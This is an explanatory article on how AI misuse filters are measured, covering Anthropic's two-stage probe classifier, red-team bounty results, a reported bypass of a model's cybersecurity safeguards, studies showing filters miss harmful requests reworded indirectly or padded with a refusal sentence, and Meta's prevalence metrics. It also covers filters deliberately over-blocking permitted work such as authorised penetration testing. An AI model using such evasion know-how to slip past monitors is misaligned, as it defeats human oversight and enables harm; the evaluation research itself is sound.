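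The first stage is a *linear probe*. As Claude processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Claude already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. It also averages its scores over recent tokens so one odd word doesn't trigger it.

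Training the probe was harder than running it because each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score the answer while it is still being written. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag those openings. So the researchers gave the most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. This avoids penalising the probe for low scores on harmless openings, while heavily penalising confident false alarms.

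If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a classifier that Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a *logit*, a score that is positive if harm is more likely than not and negative if it is less likely. Suppose the probe scores an exchange at 2 and the classifier scores it at −4. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the exchange would pass with a threshold of zero. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

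The second stage receives only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so it can't catch harmful ones that the probe misses. If the probe escalated 95% of harmful exchanges and the combined score caught 95% of those, the whole filter would have a recall of about 90%.

### A month of hidden scores

The shadow run used traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. If the probe had made the decision alone at the same threshold, it would have refused about 5.5%.

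Shadow mode is well suited to measuring the escalation rate, which depends on what real users ask and largely determines how much computing power the filter needs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the new system needs about a fortieth as much as a single classifier that reads every exchange.

The paper is inconsistent about where the 0.05% comes from. The main text attributes it to the shadow run, but an appendix says the refusal rates for all the systems compared come from the first week after deployment. If the filter was already refusing requests that week, users' reactions may have affected the figure.

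### Why the earlier figures differ

Anthropic's announcement of the new system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, presents the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues also list a rate of 0.073% for the previous generation, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

Sharma and colleagues tested a filter for chemical weapons on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points compared with Claude alone, or about 19 more refused conversations. According to Anthropic's 2025 post, the increase wasn't statistically significant, so the data are also consistent with a true increase of 0.073 points.

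The 0.073% is the refusal rate of a later filter of the same general design, which covered all CBRN weapons. It refused less than the earlier filter despite its broader subject, probably in large part because Anthropic set its thresholds to allow fewer false positives. Both teams tuned their filters on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Sharma and colleagues let false positives rise by up to 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations and accepted up to 5% on single questions, while Cunningham and colleagues set a limit of 0.1%.

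An operator can get almost any refusal rate by moving the threshold. An early prototype that Sharma and colleagues had tuned for robustness refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. An improved CBRN version refused about 1.74%.

The units also differ, since the 0.38% is a share of conversations and Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as a share of queries. If each query in a ten-query conversation had an independent 0.05% chance of being refused, about 0.5% of such conversations would contain a refusal, which is more than the 0.38%.

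### What the 0.05% measures

The 0.05% is a flag rate, but Anthropic's announcement calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false positive rate. Calling it that requires checking the flagged exchanges, or at least assuming that hardly any were real attempts to get help with weapons. Cunningham and colleagues don't report checking them.

The figure still puts an upper limit on wrongful refusals. The filter would have refused about 500 exchanges in a million, so it would have wrongly refused at most that many. If 450 of them were real jailbreak attempts, it would have wrongly refused only 50. A company can therefore learn a lot from a low flag rate about whether a filter will annoy its customers, without labelling any exchanges.

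Even when the average refusal rate is low, a few users can be refused much more often. If all the flags fell on the 1% of exchanges about chemistry and biology, the filter would refuse 5% of those. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter raised false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did.

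Like any flag rate, the 0.05% doesn't measure recall. Reading random exchanges to find what the filter missed would be impractical here. If one exchange in ten million were a successful jailbreak, then by the rule of three, reviewers would need to read about 30 million exchanges for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

It would be more efficient to sample the exchanges that the probe escalated and the second stage cleared. These made up about 5.45% of the traffic and should contain a higher share of harmful exchanges than the rest. A sample would help show harmful exchanges that the second stage missed, but not those that the probe missed.

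### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports error rates that a shadow run can't supply. The researchers tested probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes score only the user's prompt, not the model's answer. The researchers had separate collections of attacks and harmless prompts, so they could measure misses as well as false alarms.

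Some probes had both a low flag rate and very poor recall. One, trained only on short prompts, flagged 0.5% of very long harmless prompts and missed 99% of very long attacks. Another flagged none of the harmless prompts and missed 88% of the attacks. In a shadow run on long prompts, both would have appeared to disrupt very few users, and the log would not have shown that they missed most attacks.

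The probe that the researchers selected for further study did much better on long prompts, missing 3% of attacks. Its results on short prompts were mixed:

| Short prompts | Error |
|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests | Flagged 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about cybersecurity | Flagged 6.7% |
| Ordinary attack requests | Missed 8.6% |
| Attack requests that a language model had disguised | Missed 42% |

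The first two rows show how much a flag rate depends on who is using the system. A service for security professionals would have far more false alarms than a general coding assistant, even with the same probe and threshold.

Google also assumed that real misuse is rare. It treated samples of ordinary user traffic as harmless, and when choosing a threshold it gave false alarms on these prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks. The assumption has little effect on the measured false positive rate, which would be off by at most about 0.1 percentage points even if one sampled prompt in 1,000 was an attack.

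Like Anthropic, Google combined a probe with a larger model. Google's probe decides the clear cases, where its score is very high or very low, and passes only the uncertain ones to a Gemini model. When the larger model handled about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues don't report how often those fire on live traffic. They also say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

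### Paying people to break it

Anthropic tested the new filter's resistance to attackers through *red-teaming*, in which people try to break a system so that its developer can fix it. Participants tried to find one method that would make the model answer all eight forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $35,000. The researchers counted an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

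Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. None found a method that answered all eight questions in that much detail. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with their earlier systems:

| System | Refusal rate on live traffic | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
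| Previous generation | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Single classifier reading prompt and answer | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| New system with a probe | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The new system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but one discovery is weak evidence. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The difference from the two-stage system without a probe is about what chance would produce. Participants also learn from their own failures, so the attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between campaigns. The new system's clearest advantage is that it uses less compute.

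A reward programme can also miss jailbreaks that more skilled attackers find. The programme produced no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside it found some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

The length of a test also affects its result. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack an earlier filter for a week, and left the filter unchanged during that time. Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

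On the other hand, participants had help that a real attacker wouldn't have. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic could also update a live filter after noticing that someone kept triggering it. So one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts isn't an estimate of how often real attackers succeed.

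Red-teaming also tests whether blocking works, which a shadow run can't do because the filter blocks nothing. During the first reward programme, a programming error let participants keep receiving text for a short while after the filter had flagged an answer. The filter had flagged these answers correctly, so the error wouldn't have shown up in a log of triggers.

### Once the filter starts refusing

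The flag rate from a shadow run may not last once the filter starts refusing requests, because people then change what they type.

Ordinary users rephrase requests that a filter has blocked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for a newer model, advises them that editing the message before retrying often helps. Suppose a filter refuses 500 exchanges in a million, half of those users rephrase, and the filter flags 40% of the new versions. That adds 100 flags and raises the flag rate by about a fifth, although nobody has asked for anything new.

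The rate could also fall. In shadow mode, a student can continue a long conversation about viruses even if every turn triggers the filter. With enforcement on, the student may give up after the first refusal or take such questions elsewhere. Nobody can calculate from the shadow log which effect will be larger.

Attackers also learn from refusals, since each one shows them that an approach failed. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to disrupt what it calls coordinated attacks on its safeguards. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it also tried hiding one safeguard, which covered requests about developing advanced language models. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company said that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while it could target a hidden one more narrowly, with very few false positives. It then decided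 that hiding the safeguard was wrong and said it would tell users whenever it flagged a request.

Anthropic soon had to change the filters on Fable 5 in response to an attack. When it launched the model on 9 June, Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a reward programme without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. By 12 June the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. It imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone.

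Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, so one successful attack had made the filter worse for ordinary users. A shadow run before the launch couldn't have counted those extra flags.

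### Over-blocking and the November pause

Besides weapons, Fable 5's safeguards at launch covered cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a safeguard is triggered, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

That figure can't be compared directly with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. Even so, the filters were much broader than before, and Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained about them.

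Much of the over-blocking was deliberate. Anthropic set the filters to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a *safety margin*, to reduce the chance of missing dangerous ones. Its cybersecurity guidelines also call for blocking authorised penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems, because the filter can't verify the permission. Blocking such a request counts towards the flag rate but not the false positive rate, even though it prevents the tester from using the model for authorised work.

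In August Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. The drop could mean that the filter raised fewer false alarms or that it had started missing dangerous requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful and risky content, but gives no figure for recall.

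Anthropic says a later model, Fable 5.1, had fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, although its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. The company's help page still advises against using either Fable model for professional biology research. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 also uses the two-stage design, in which a probe checks every request and a second model judges whatever the probe flags.

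On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic will wait until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Until those models are released, only Anthropic's staff and the testers it approves can attack the models' filters, so the company will again have to rely on red-teaming to decide whether the filters are ready for the public.

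## An experiment on which harmful requests trigger a filter

Some of the requests that trigger a filter are ones the model would have refused anyway. Neither a flag rate, like the one from Anthropic's shadow run, nor recall on a set of harmful prompts separates these from requests the model would have answered. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, therefore measured recall separately on the requests a model refused and the requests it answered. All seven filters had lower recall on the requests the model answered.

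### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them so that each had three versions. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version spells it out. Other language models checked that all three still asked for the same thing. Two people checked a sample of 100, and one agreed in 97% of cases and the other in 100%. They could usually pick out the indirect version but often put the direct and blunt versions in the wrong order, so the contrast between those two is less reliable.

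The rewriting model refused to work on 29 other requests, mostly about biology, and Karne dropped them. The results therefore provide little evidence about filters for biological weapons, such as Anthropic's.

Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the requested help. Of the seven filters, four were classifiers applied to the request's text and two were probes on Gemma's activations. The seventh, Latent Guard, compares Gemma's activations on a request with its activations on prompts known to be harmful or harmless. Karne set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot users.

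Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. The filters flagged the indirect requests least often, even though Gemma answered those most. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, flagged 94% of the blunt versions but only 15% of the indirect ones. The table shows recall on the indirect versions.

| Filter | Requests Gemma refused | Requests Gemma answered | Ratio |
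|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |

The gap for gpt-oss-safeguard is small enough to be due to chance, but its ratio on the direct versions was 2.0. With a second model, Qwen3-32B, the four text classifiers had ratios between 1.0 and 3.4 on the indirect versions.

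Karne tested whether an indirect request is simply a milder one, which the model is right to answer. Two automatic graders examined 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly, and judged the answers against the original request. For 297 of the requests (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful. Two people read about 200 of the answers and judged nearly all of them to be usable help with the original request.

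### Why the filter and the model miss the same requests

Karne thinks the model and the filters both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. One experiment supports this, though it tested only one filter, Qwen3Guard. Karne calculated how the filter's activations change, on average, when a request is reworded from indirect to blunt, then added that change to its activations on indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The share flagged rose from 26% to 100%, even though the text stayed the same. Adding a random change of the same size had no effect. Adding a change calculated from rewording harmless requests in the same way raised the share to 96%, so the filter seems to respond to bluntness itself.

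Filters that read the model's activations may also miss harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 15 models on reworded prompts. They set each filter to flag as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. At that setting, the models typically refused 32% of the harmful prompts. Latent Guard caught 23% when it read the activations at the end of the request, and 44% when it read them just before the reply. But the second reading closely tracked whether the model being tested was about to refuse. Such a filter is a poor check on the model, because wording that gets the model to answer tends to lower the filter's score too.

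Combining filters helped little. The best single filter let through 153 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording. Two filters that each flag 1% of harmless prompts can together flag up to 2%, so Karne adjusted both to flag fewer prompts until the pair flagged 1%. The best pair then let through 163 requests, and all seven filters together let through 184. Averaging two filters' scores beat the best single filter for only one of the 21 pairs, which let through 133.

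### Retraining the filter

Retraining worked better. Karne trained versions of Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested them on the rest, including 105 indirect requests that Gemma had answered. Karne again set each version's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

| Training examples | Recall on answered requests | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with violent words flagged |
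|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original filter) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 14% |
| The same, plus harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 4% | 0% | 10% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16% | 11% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9% |

Training on harmful requests in all three wordings made the filter treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings mostly fixed this. The filter in the third row had the opposite problem, because the added harmless examples were mostly indirect and it learned to pass indirect requests whether or not they were harmful. A further version was trained with extra harmless examples containing violent words and a penalty for changing its scores on harmless text. It flagged 4.8% of harmless requests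 containing violent words and kept its recall at 88%.

All these versions would flag about 1% of ordinary traffic, whether their recall was 4% or 98%.

The test requests came from the same benchmarks and rewriting process as the training requests, which probably inflated the result. On 24 other sets of harmful prompts, average recall for the version in the last row rose from 44% to only 55%.

### What the log would contain

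If the 647 indirect requests had arrived as live traffic, Llama Guard 3 would have logged 95 triggers:

| | Gemma refused | Gemma answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flagged | 81 | 14 | 95 |
| Filter passed | 226 | 326 | 552 |
| Total | 307 | 340 | 647 |

In 81 of the 95 flagged cases, Gemma refused all eight times. Those flags record an attempt, but blocking the request would have prevented nothing. Blocking could have prevented an answer only in the other 14. The filter also passed 326 requests that Gemma answered.

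A request counted as answered if at least one of eight replies was helpful, so a user who asked only once would get fewer answers than this. But eight refusals in a row are consistent with a true answer rate of up to 31%, so some of the 81 flags could have mattered if the user had kept trying.

If the same people had asked bluntly at first and then learned to soften their wording, triggers in the log would have fallen from about 600 to 95, while the number of requests Gemma answered would have risen from 12 to 340. Someone who saw only the trigger count might conclude that misuse had declined.

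The 85% share of flags that fell on refused requests doesn't apply to a live service, because Karne didn't measure how often real users word harmful requests indirectly, and the benchmark contains no harmless traffic. If all 100 harmful exchanges in the earlier example of a million exchanges a day were worded indirectly, Llama Guard 3 would flag about 15 of them at Karne's threshold, including 2 that Gemma would answer. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless exchanges.

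### Recording the response beside the trigger

An operator who stores the model's response with each trigger can separate the 14 flags on requests the model answered from the 81 on requests it refused. This is easier with enforcement off, because the model never responds to a prompt that the filter blocks. With enforcement on, the operator would have to send blocked prompts to the model afterwards and keep the replies hidden. Flags on refused requests are still worth keeping, since they can reveal an account that tries one wording after another. To find the 326 answered requests that the filter didn't flag, the operator would also have to check responses to unflagged requests.

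For each of 970 test prompts, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, recorded whether the model answered, the model refused, the filter blocked the prompt or the filter blocked the response. When their filter, Jev, read only prompts, it blocked 698 of the 720 harmful ones. Without a filter, the model had answered 510 of those 698 and refused the rest, so about 27% of Jev's blocks were redundant, compared with 85% for Llama Guard 3. The small model refused only 27% of all the harmful prompts, and because Jev blocked nearly all of them, the redundant share of its blocks had to be close to that rate.

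Searching replies for phrases such as "I can't help" is an easy way to record refusals, but it's unreliable. Mishra and colleagues report an audit in which only 13 of 135 replies that this method had counted as answers gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or watered-down answers, or refusals in different words. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used the same method with their less cautious model and found that 34 of 40 supposed answers were harmful. An operator therefore needs a person or a model to read the replies. Karne used a model, which seems to have undercounted answers because it classed some replies as evasive when human readers considered them helpful.

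### Filters that read the response

Karne's filters scored only the request. A filter that reads the whole exchange, as Anthropic's does, could also catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared these options using Azure's classifiers and 1,250 test conversations that people had labelled. Only 37 of the 618 harmful prompts led to a harmful answer. Another 9 harmful answers came from harmless prompts, which even a perfect prompt filter would have let through.

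| What the filter read | Conversations blocked | Harmful answers stopped, out of 46 | Share of blocks that stopped one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 622 | 30 | 5% |
| Response | 120 | 16 | 13% |
| Both | 651 | 34 | 5% |

A trigger from the response filter was more likely than one from the prompt filter to indicate a harmful answer. But it missed 30 of the 46, nearly twice as many as the prompt filter, so checking the response wasn't safer here. Annotators had written the prompts to fit set categories and severity levels, which may have made them easier for a prompt filter to recognise than Karne's indirect requests.

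Hu and colleagues also replayed 150,454 real inputs from two days of traffic. Filtering both prompts and responses blocked about 224 conversations, and filtering responses alone blocked about 172. The 52 extra blocks reduced the number of harmful answers by only about two. An automatic grader judged which answers were harmful, and privacy rules kept anyone from reading the conversations to check its labels.

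A filter may also receive the response but make little use of it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) tested a filter trained on conventional data with pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. The filter classified both responses correctly in only 13.9% of pairs, because its classifications depended mostly on the prompt. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a refusal sentence to a harmful response can also cause response filters to classify it as safe.

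### A test in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk

Karne's requests were all in English, but Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial filter in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The filter, Tuteliq Detect, screens messages on platforms for young people, so there were no chatbot refusals to compare with its flags. Language models wrote the 2,332 test messages, about half of them harmful, covering fraud, money-mule recruitment, social engineering, romance scams, gambling and bullying. Many of the harmless messages, such as a bank's genuine warning about fraud, closely resembled harmful ones.

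Tuzhykov calculated cautious precision figures for each type of harm, using the low end of the 95% range for recall and the high end for the false positive rate. The last three columns below show the results of the same calculation for each language.

| Language | Messages | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 1% prevalence | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,410 | 88.6% | 1.3% | 27% | 65% | 80% |
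| Ukrainian | 337 | 92.6% | 4.3% | 9% | 35% | 53% |
| Ukrainian, translated from English | 238 | 94.1% | 0.8% | 16% | 50% | 68% |
| Surzhyk | 95 | 97.9% | 0% | 11% | 38% | 57% |

The measured rates would instead give precision of 41%, 78% and 88% in English. The Surzhyk figures are low only because that sample had fewer than 50 harmless messages; the filter raised no false alarms on them. At 1% prevalence, Tuzhykov's cautious figures for English ranged from 8% for social engineering to 20% for romance scams and gambling.

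The filter was no worse at detecting harm in Ukrainian than in English. Of the 238 translated pairs, it classified 4 correctly only in English and 7 correctly only in Ukrainian, a difference well within chance. The higher false positive rate on messages written in Ukrainian came from seven messages, each made by minimally editing a harmful message to make it harmless.

Wording mattered here too, though much less than in Karne's experiment. Recall was 94% on overt messages and 88% on subtle ones. The speaker mattered more, as the filter flagged 95% of messages from perpetrators but only 64% of bystanders' reports of ongoing harm. Tuzhykov sent these reports without the settings the service offers for them.

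Real traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms than these deliberately difficult messages. The filter may also catch a smaller share of harmful messages in real traffic, because it caught 19 of 28 from a language model that had written none of the other test messages. A company engaged by the filter's vendor funded the study, although Tuzhykov reports that the vendor had no editorial control.

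The vendor released new versions almost daily, so an operator would need to log which version it was using. Tuzhykov resent 443 messages unchanged to the next day's version, and recall rose from 90% to 97% while the false positive rate rose from 2.2% to 3.1%.

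## Meta's prevalence estimates and the harm a filter misses

Karne could count each filter's misses because every request in the main test was harmful. To estimate misses on a live service, an operator has to have people read a sample of the traffic. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does this regularly and publishes the results as *prevalence*. It also publishes a *proactive rate*, which, despite its name, doesn't measure how much its filters catch.

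### How a rate of 97% can hide most violations

Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) defines the rate as the number of items the company found and acted on before any user reported them, divided by all the items it acted on. Neither number includes violations that nobody found.

Suppose 100,000 posts break the rules against hate speech. Filters find 2,910 of them, and user reports lead Meta to remove another 90. The proactive rate is 2,910 out of 3,000, or 97%, while 97,000 posts stay up. If Meta then made it harder to report a post, and reports led to only 30 removals, the proactive rate would rise to 99% even though Meta removed fewer posts.

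Internal documents suggest that Facebook, as Meta was then called, was in roughly this position. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries a Wall Street Journal article, reports that a senior engineer estimated in mid-2019 that automated systems removed posts responsible for just 2% of hate speech views. In March 2021 another team put the share at 3 to 5%. Facebook had also cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made its AI look more successful than it was.

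Rosen (2021) replied for the company in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. He put the proactive rate for hate speech at over 97% but conceded that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He preferred prevalence, which was about 0.05% of views and had fallen by almost half in three quarters. He also objected that counting removals leaves out posts that Facebook shows to fewer people because it isn't sure enough to delete them.

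Both sides' figures can be right. Prevalence would be low if filters removed most hate speech, but also if few people posted any, or if Facebook ranked it so low that few people saw it. To work out recall from prevalence, Meta would have to estimate how many people would have seen the posts it removed if it had left them up.

News reports still cite Meta's proactive rate. The New Indian Express's *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026) reports that Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97% of them proactively. Meta counts content as proactive if the company finds it before any user reports it, however long people had been seeing it. In July, after news reports about Instagram ads in India that broke its rules on child exploitation, Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on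 Our Apps* (2026) said that the company had already disabled several of the ads. Meta removed more after a later investigation. In October, its *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026) announced AI sweeps for material in ads that earlier systems had missed.

### Sampling what people see

Prevalence is the share of views that show violating content. Meta's *Prevalence metric* explains that the company counts views rather than posts because it wants to measure how much people were affected, and a post might get a million views or none. Reviewers label a random sample of views, including views of posts that no filter flagged. Because reviewers sometimes make mistakes, Meta may have two people label the same view and a third settle any disagreement.

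With simple random sampling, Meta would need to label about 770,000 views to estimate a prevalence of 0.2% to within 0.01 percentage points. For some violations, it therefore samples more heavily where they are more common, such as in Groups. For the rarest violations, such as terrorist propaganda, it may find too few cases to estimate prevalence, in which case it gives only an upper limit.

*Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) identified only three companies that published comparable estimates: Facebook, YouTube and Snap. It also pointed out that a rising count of takedowns could mean more hate speech, stricter moderation or a change in the rules. According to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), an outside advisory group found the company's measures reasonable and its accuracy audits well designed,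 "if executed as described", but wanted more transparency about how Facebook finds violations.

Many people can also see violations even when prevalence is low. At a prevalence of 0.07%, someone who views 1,000 posts a week sees 0.7 violating posts on average. If every view were equally likely to be of a violating post, about half of such users would see at least one in a given week. Meta's estimates also leave out private conversations and count only what Meta's rules prohibit.

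These choices matter for a dispute that reached court in 2026, in which American states accused Meta of hiding the risks its apps posed to children. Meta denied this. The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) reports testimony by Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, that internal research showed young users having harmful experiences at rates well above those the company disclosed. The share of users who have harmful experiences can be far higher than the share of views that contain harmful content, and both figures can be correct. But a reader who sees only the share of views may badly underestimate how many children are affected.

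Meta agreed in August to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, subject to the judge's approval. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), the terms include an independent auditor with broad access to information and a ban on misleading statements about safety features.

### After Meta narrowed its enforcement

In January 2025 Meta said it would concentrate its automated enforcement on illegal and severe content and rely more on user reports for the rest. It had estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes. It switched off some automated systems and raised the thresholds of others. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that mistakes in the United States fell by half, and that both the amount of content the company acted on and the proactive rate fell in a range of areas.

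Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. The largest change over the following year was in violent and graphic content on Facebook:

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
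| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled, but the published figures can't show how much of the increase was due to weaker enforcement. The third row is the hardest to interpret, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the rise mainly to better training and new workflows for reviewers. When violations are this rare, small changes in labelling have a large effect on measured prevalence. If 0.05% of views are violating and reviewers wrongly mark just 0.1% of the harmless ones, the measured prevalence is about 0.15%. Meta could separate the effect of labelling from that of enforcement by having the newly trained reviewers relabel a sample from an earlier quarter.

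Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI tools would help measure prevalence, starting with the next reports. That would make larger samples practical. But if the AI that labels the sample resembles the AI that filters the platform, the two may miss the same posts, as Karne's filters and Gemma often did, and the estimate would leave those posts out. Meta says in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) that using language models for enforcement helped cut the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%.

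Meta now also publishes its precision, which was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the measure covers only content the company acted on. A platform can therefore raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations. Social Media Today made a similar objection in 2025, that a company removing far less content will make fewer mistakes. It also pointed out that proactive detection of bullying had fallen by about 20% over three quarters.

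One outside count suggests a much larger effect than Meta's figures do. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes an analysis in which language models classified comments from before and after the policy change. Threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and hateful comments from 6,900 to more than 30,000. The models' labels were only about 79% accurate, but similar errors in both periods would be unlikely to produce a fourfold rise by themselves. The analysis counted comments, some of them threats against lawmakers. Meta measures a share of views across most of its platforms, so abuse of politicians could quadruple with little effect on its average.

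### Labelling what the filter passed

Labelling only what a test flags leads to what medical researchers call *verification bias*. If only patients who test positive get a confirmatory scan, nobody discovers the cases the test missed, so the test appears to catch everyone who is ill.

In the running example of a million exchanges a day, reviewers who label all 590 flags find 90 harmful exchanges. Another 10 are among the 999,410 that the filter passed. If the reviewers also label a random sample of 10,000 passed exchanges, there is about a 90% chance that none of them is harmful. If none is, the rule of three implies that the filter could have missed up to about 300 harmful exchanges, so its recall could be anywhere from 23% (90 out of 390) to 100%.

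Lowering the upper limit from 300 misses to 10 takes about 300,000 labels, and every one has to come back "harmless". At half a minute each, that's 2,500 hours of reading. If there really are 10 misses, a sample of that size will probably contain about three of them. The best estimate would then correctly be 10 misses, but the upper limit would be roughly 25, so recall would be at least 78%.

The operator can spread the labelling over a month by reading 10,000 exchanges a day. This gives a limit on the average rate of misses for the month, but the average may hide a week with a much higher rate. If the vendor updates the filter halfway through, the operator needs a separate sample for each version.

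### Sampling more heavily at high scores

Reviewers find more misses if they concentrate on exchanges that nearly triggered the filter. Suppose 5,000 exchanges scored just below the threshold, and 8 of the 10 misses are among them. Reviewers would label all 5,000, plus a random 5,000 of the other 994,410.

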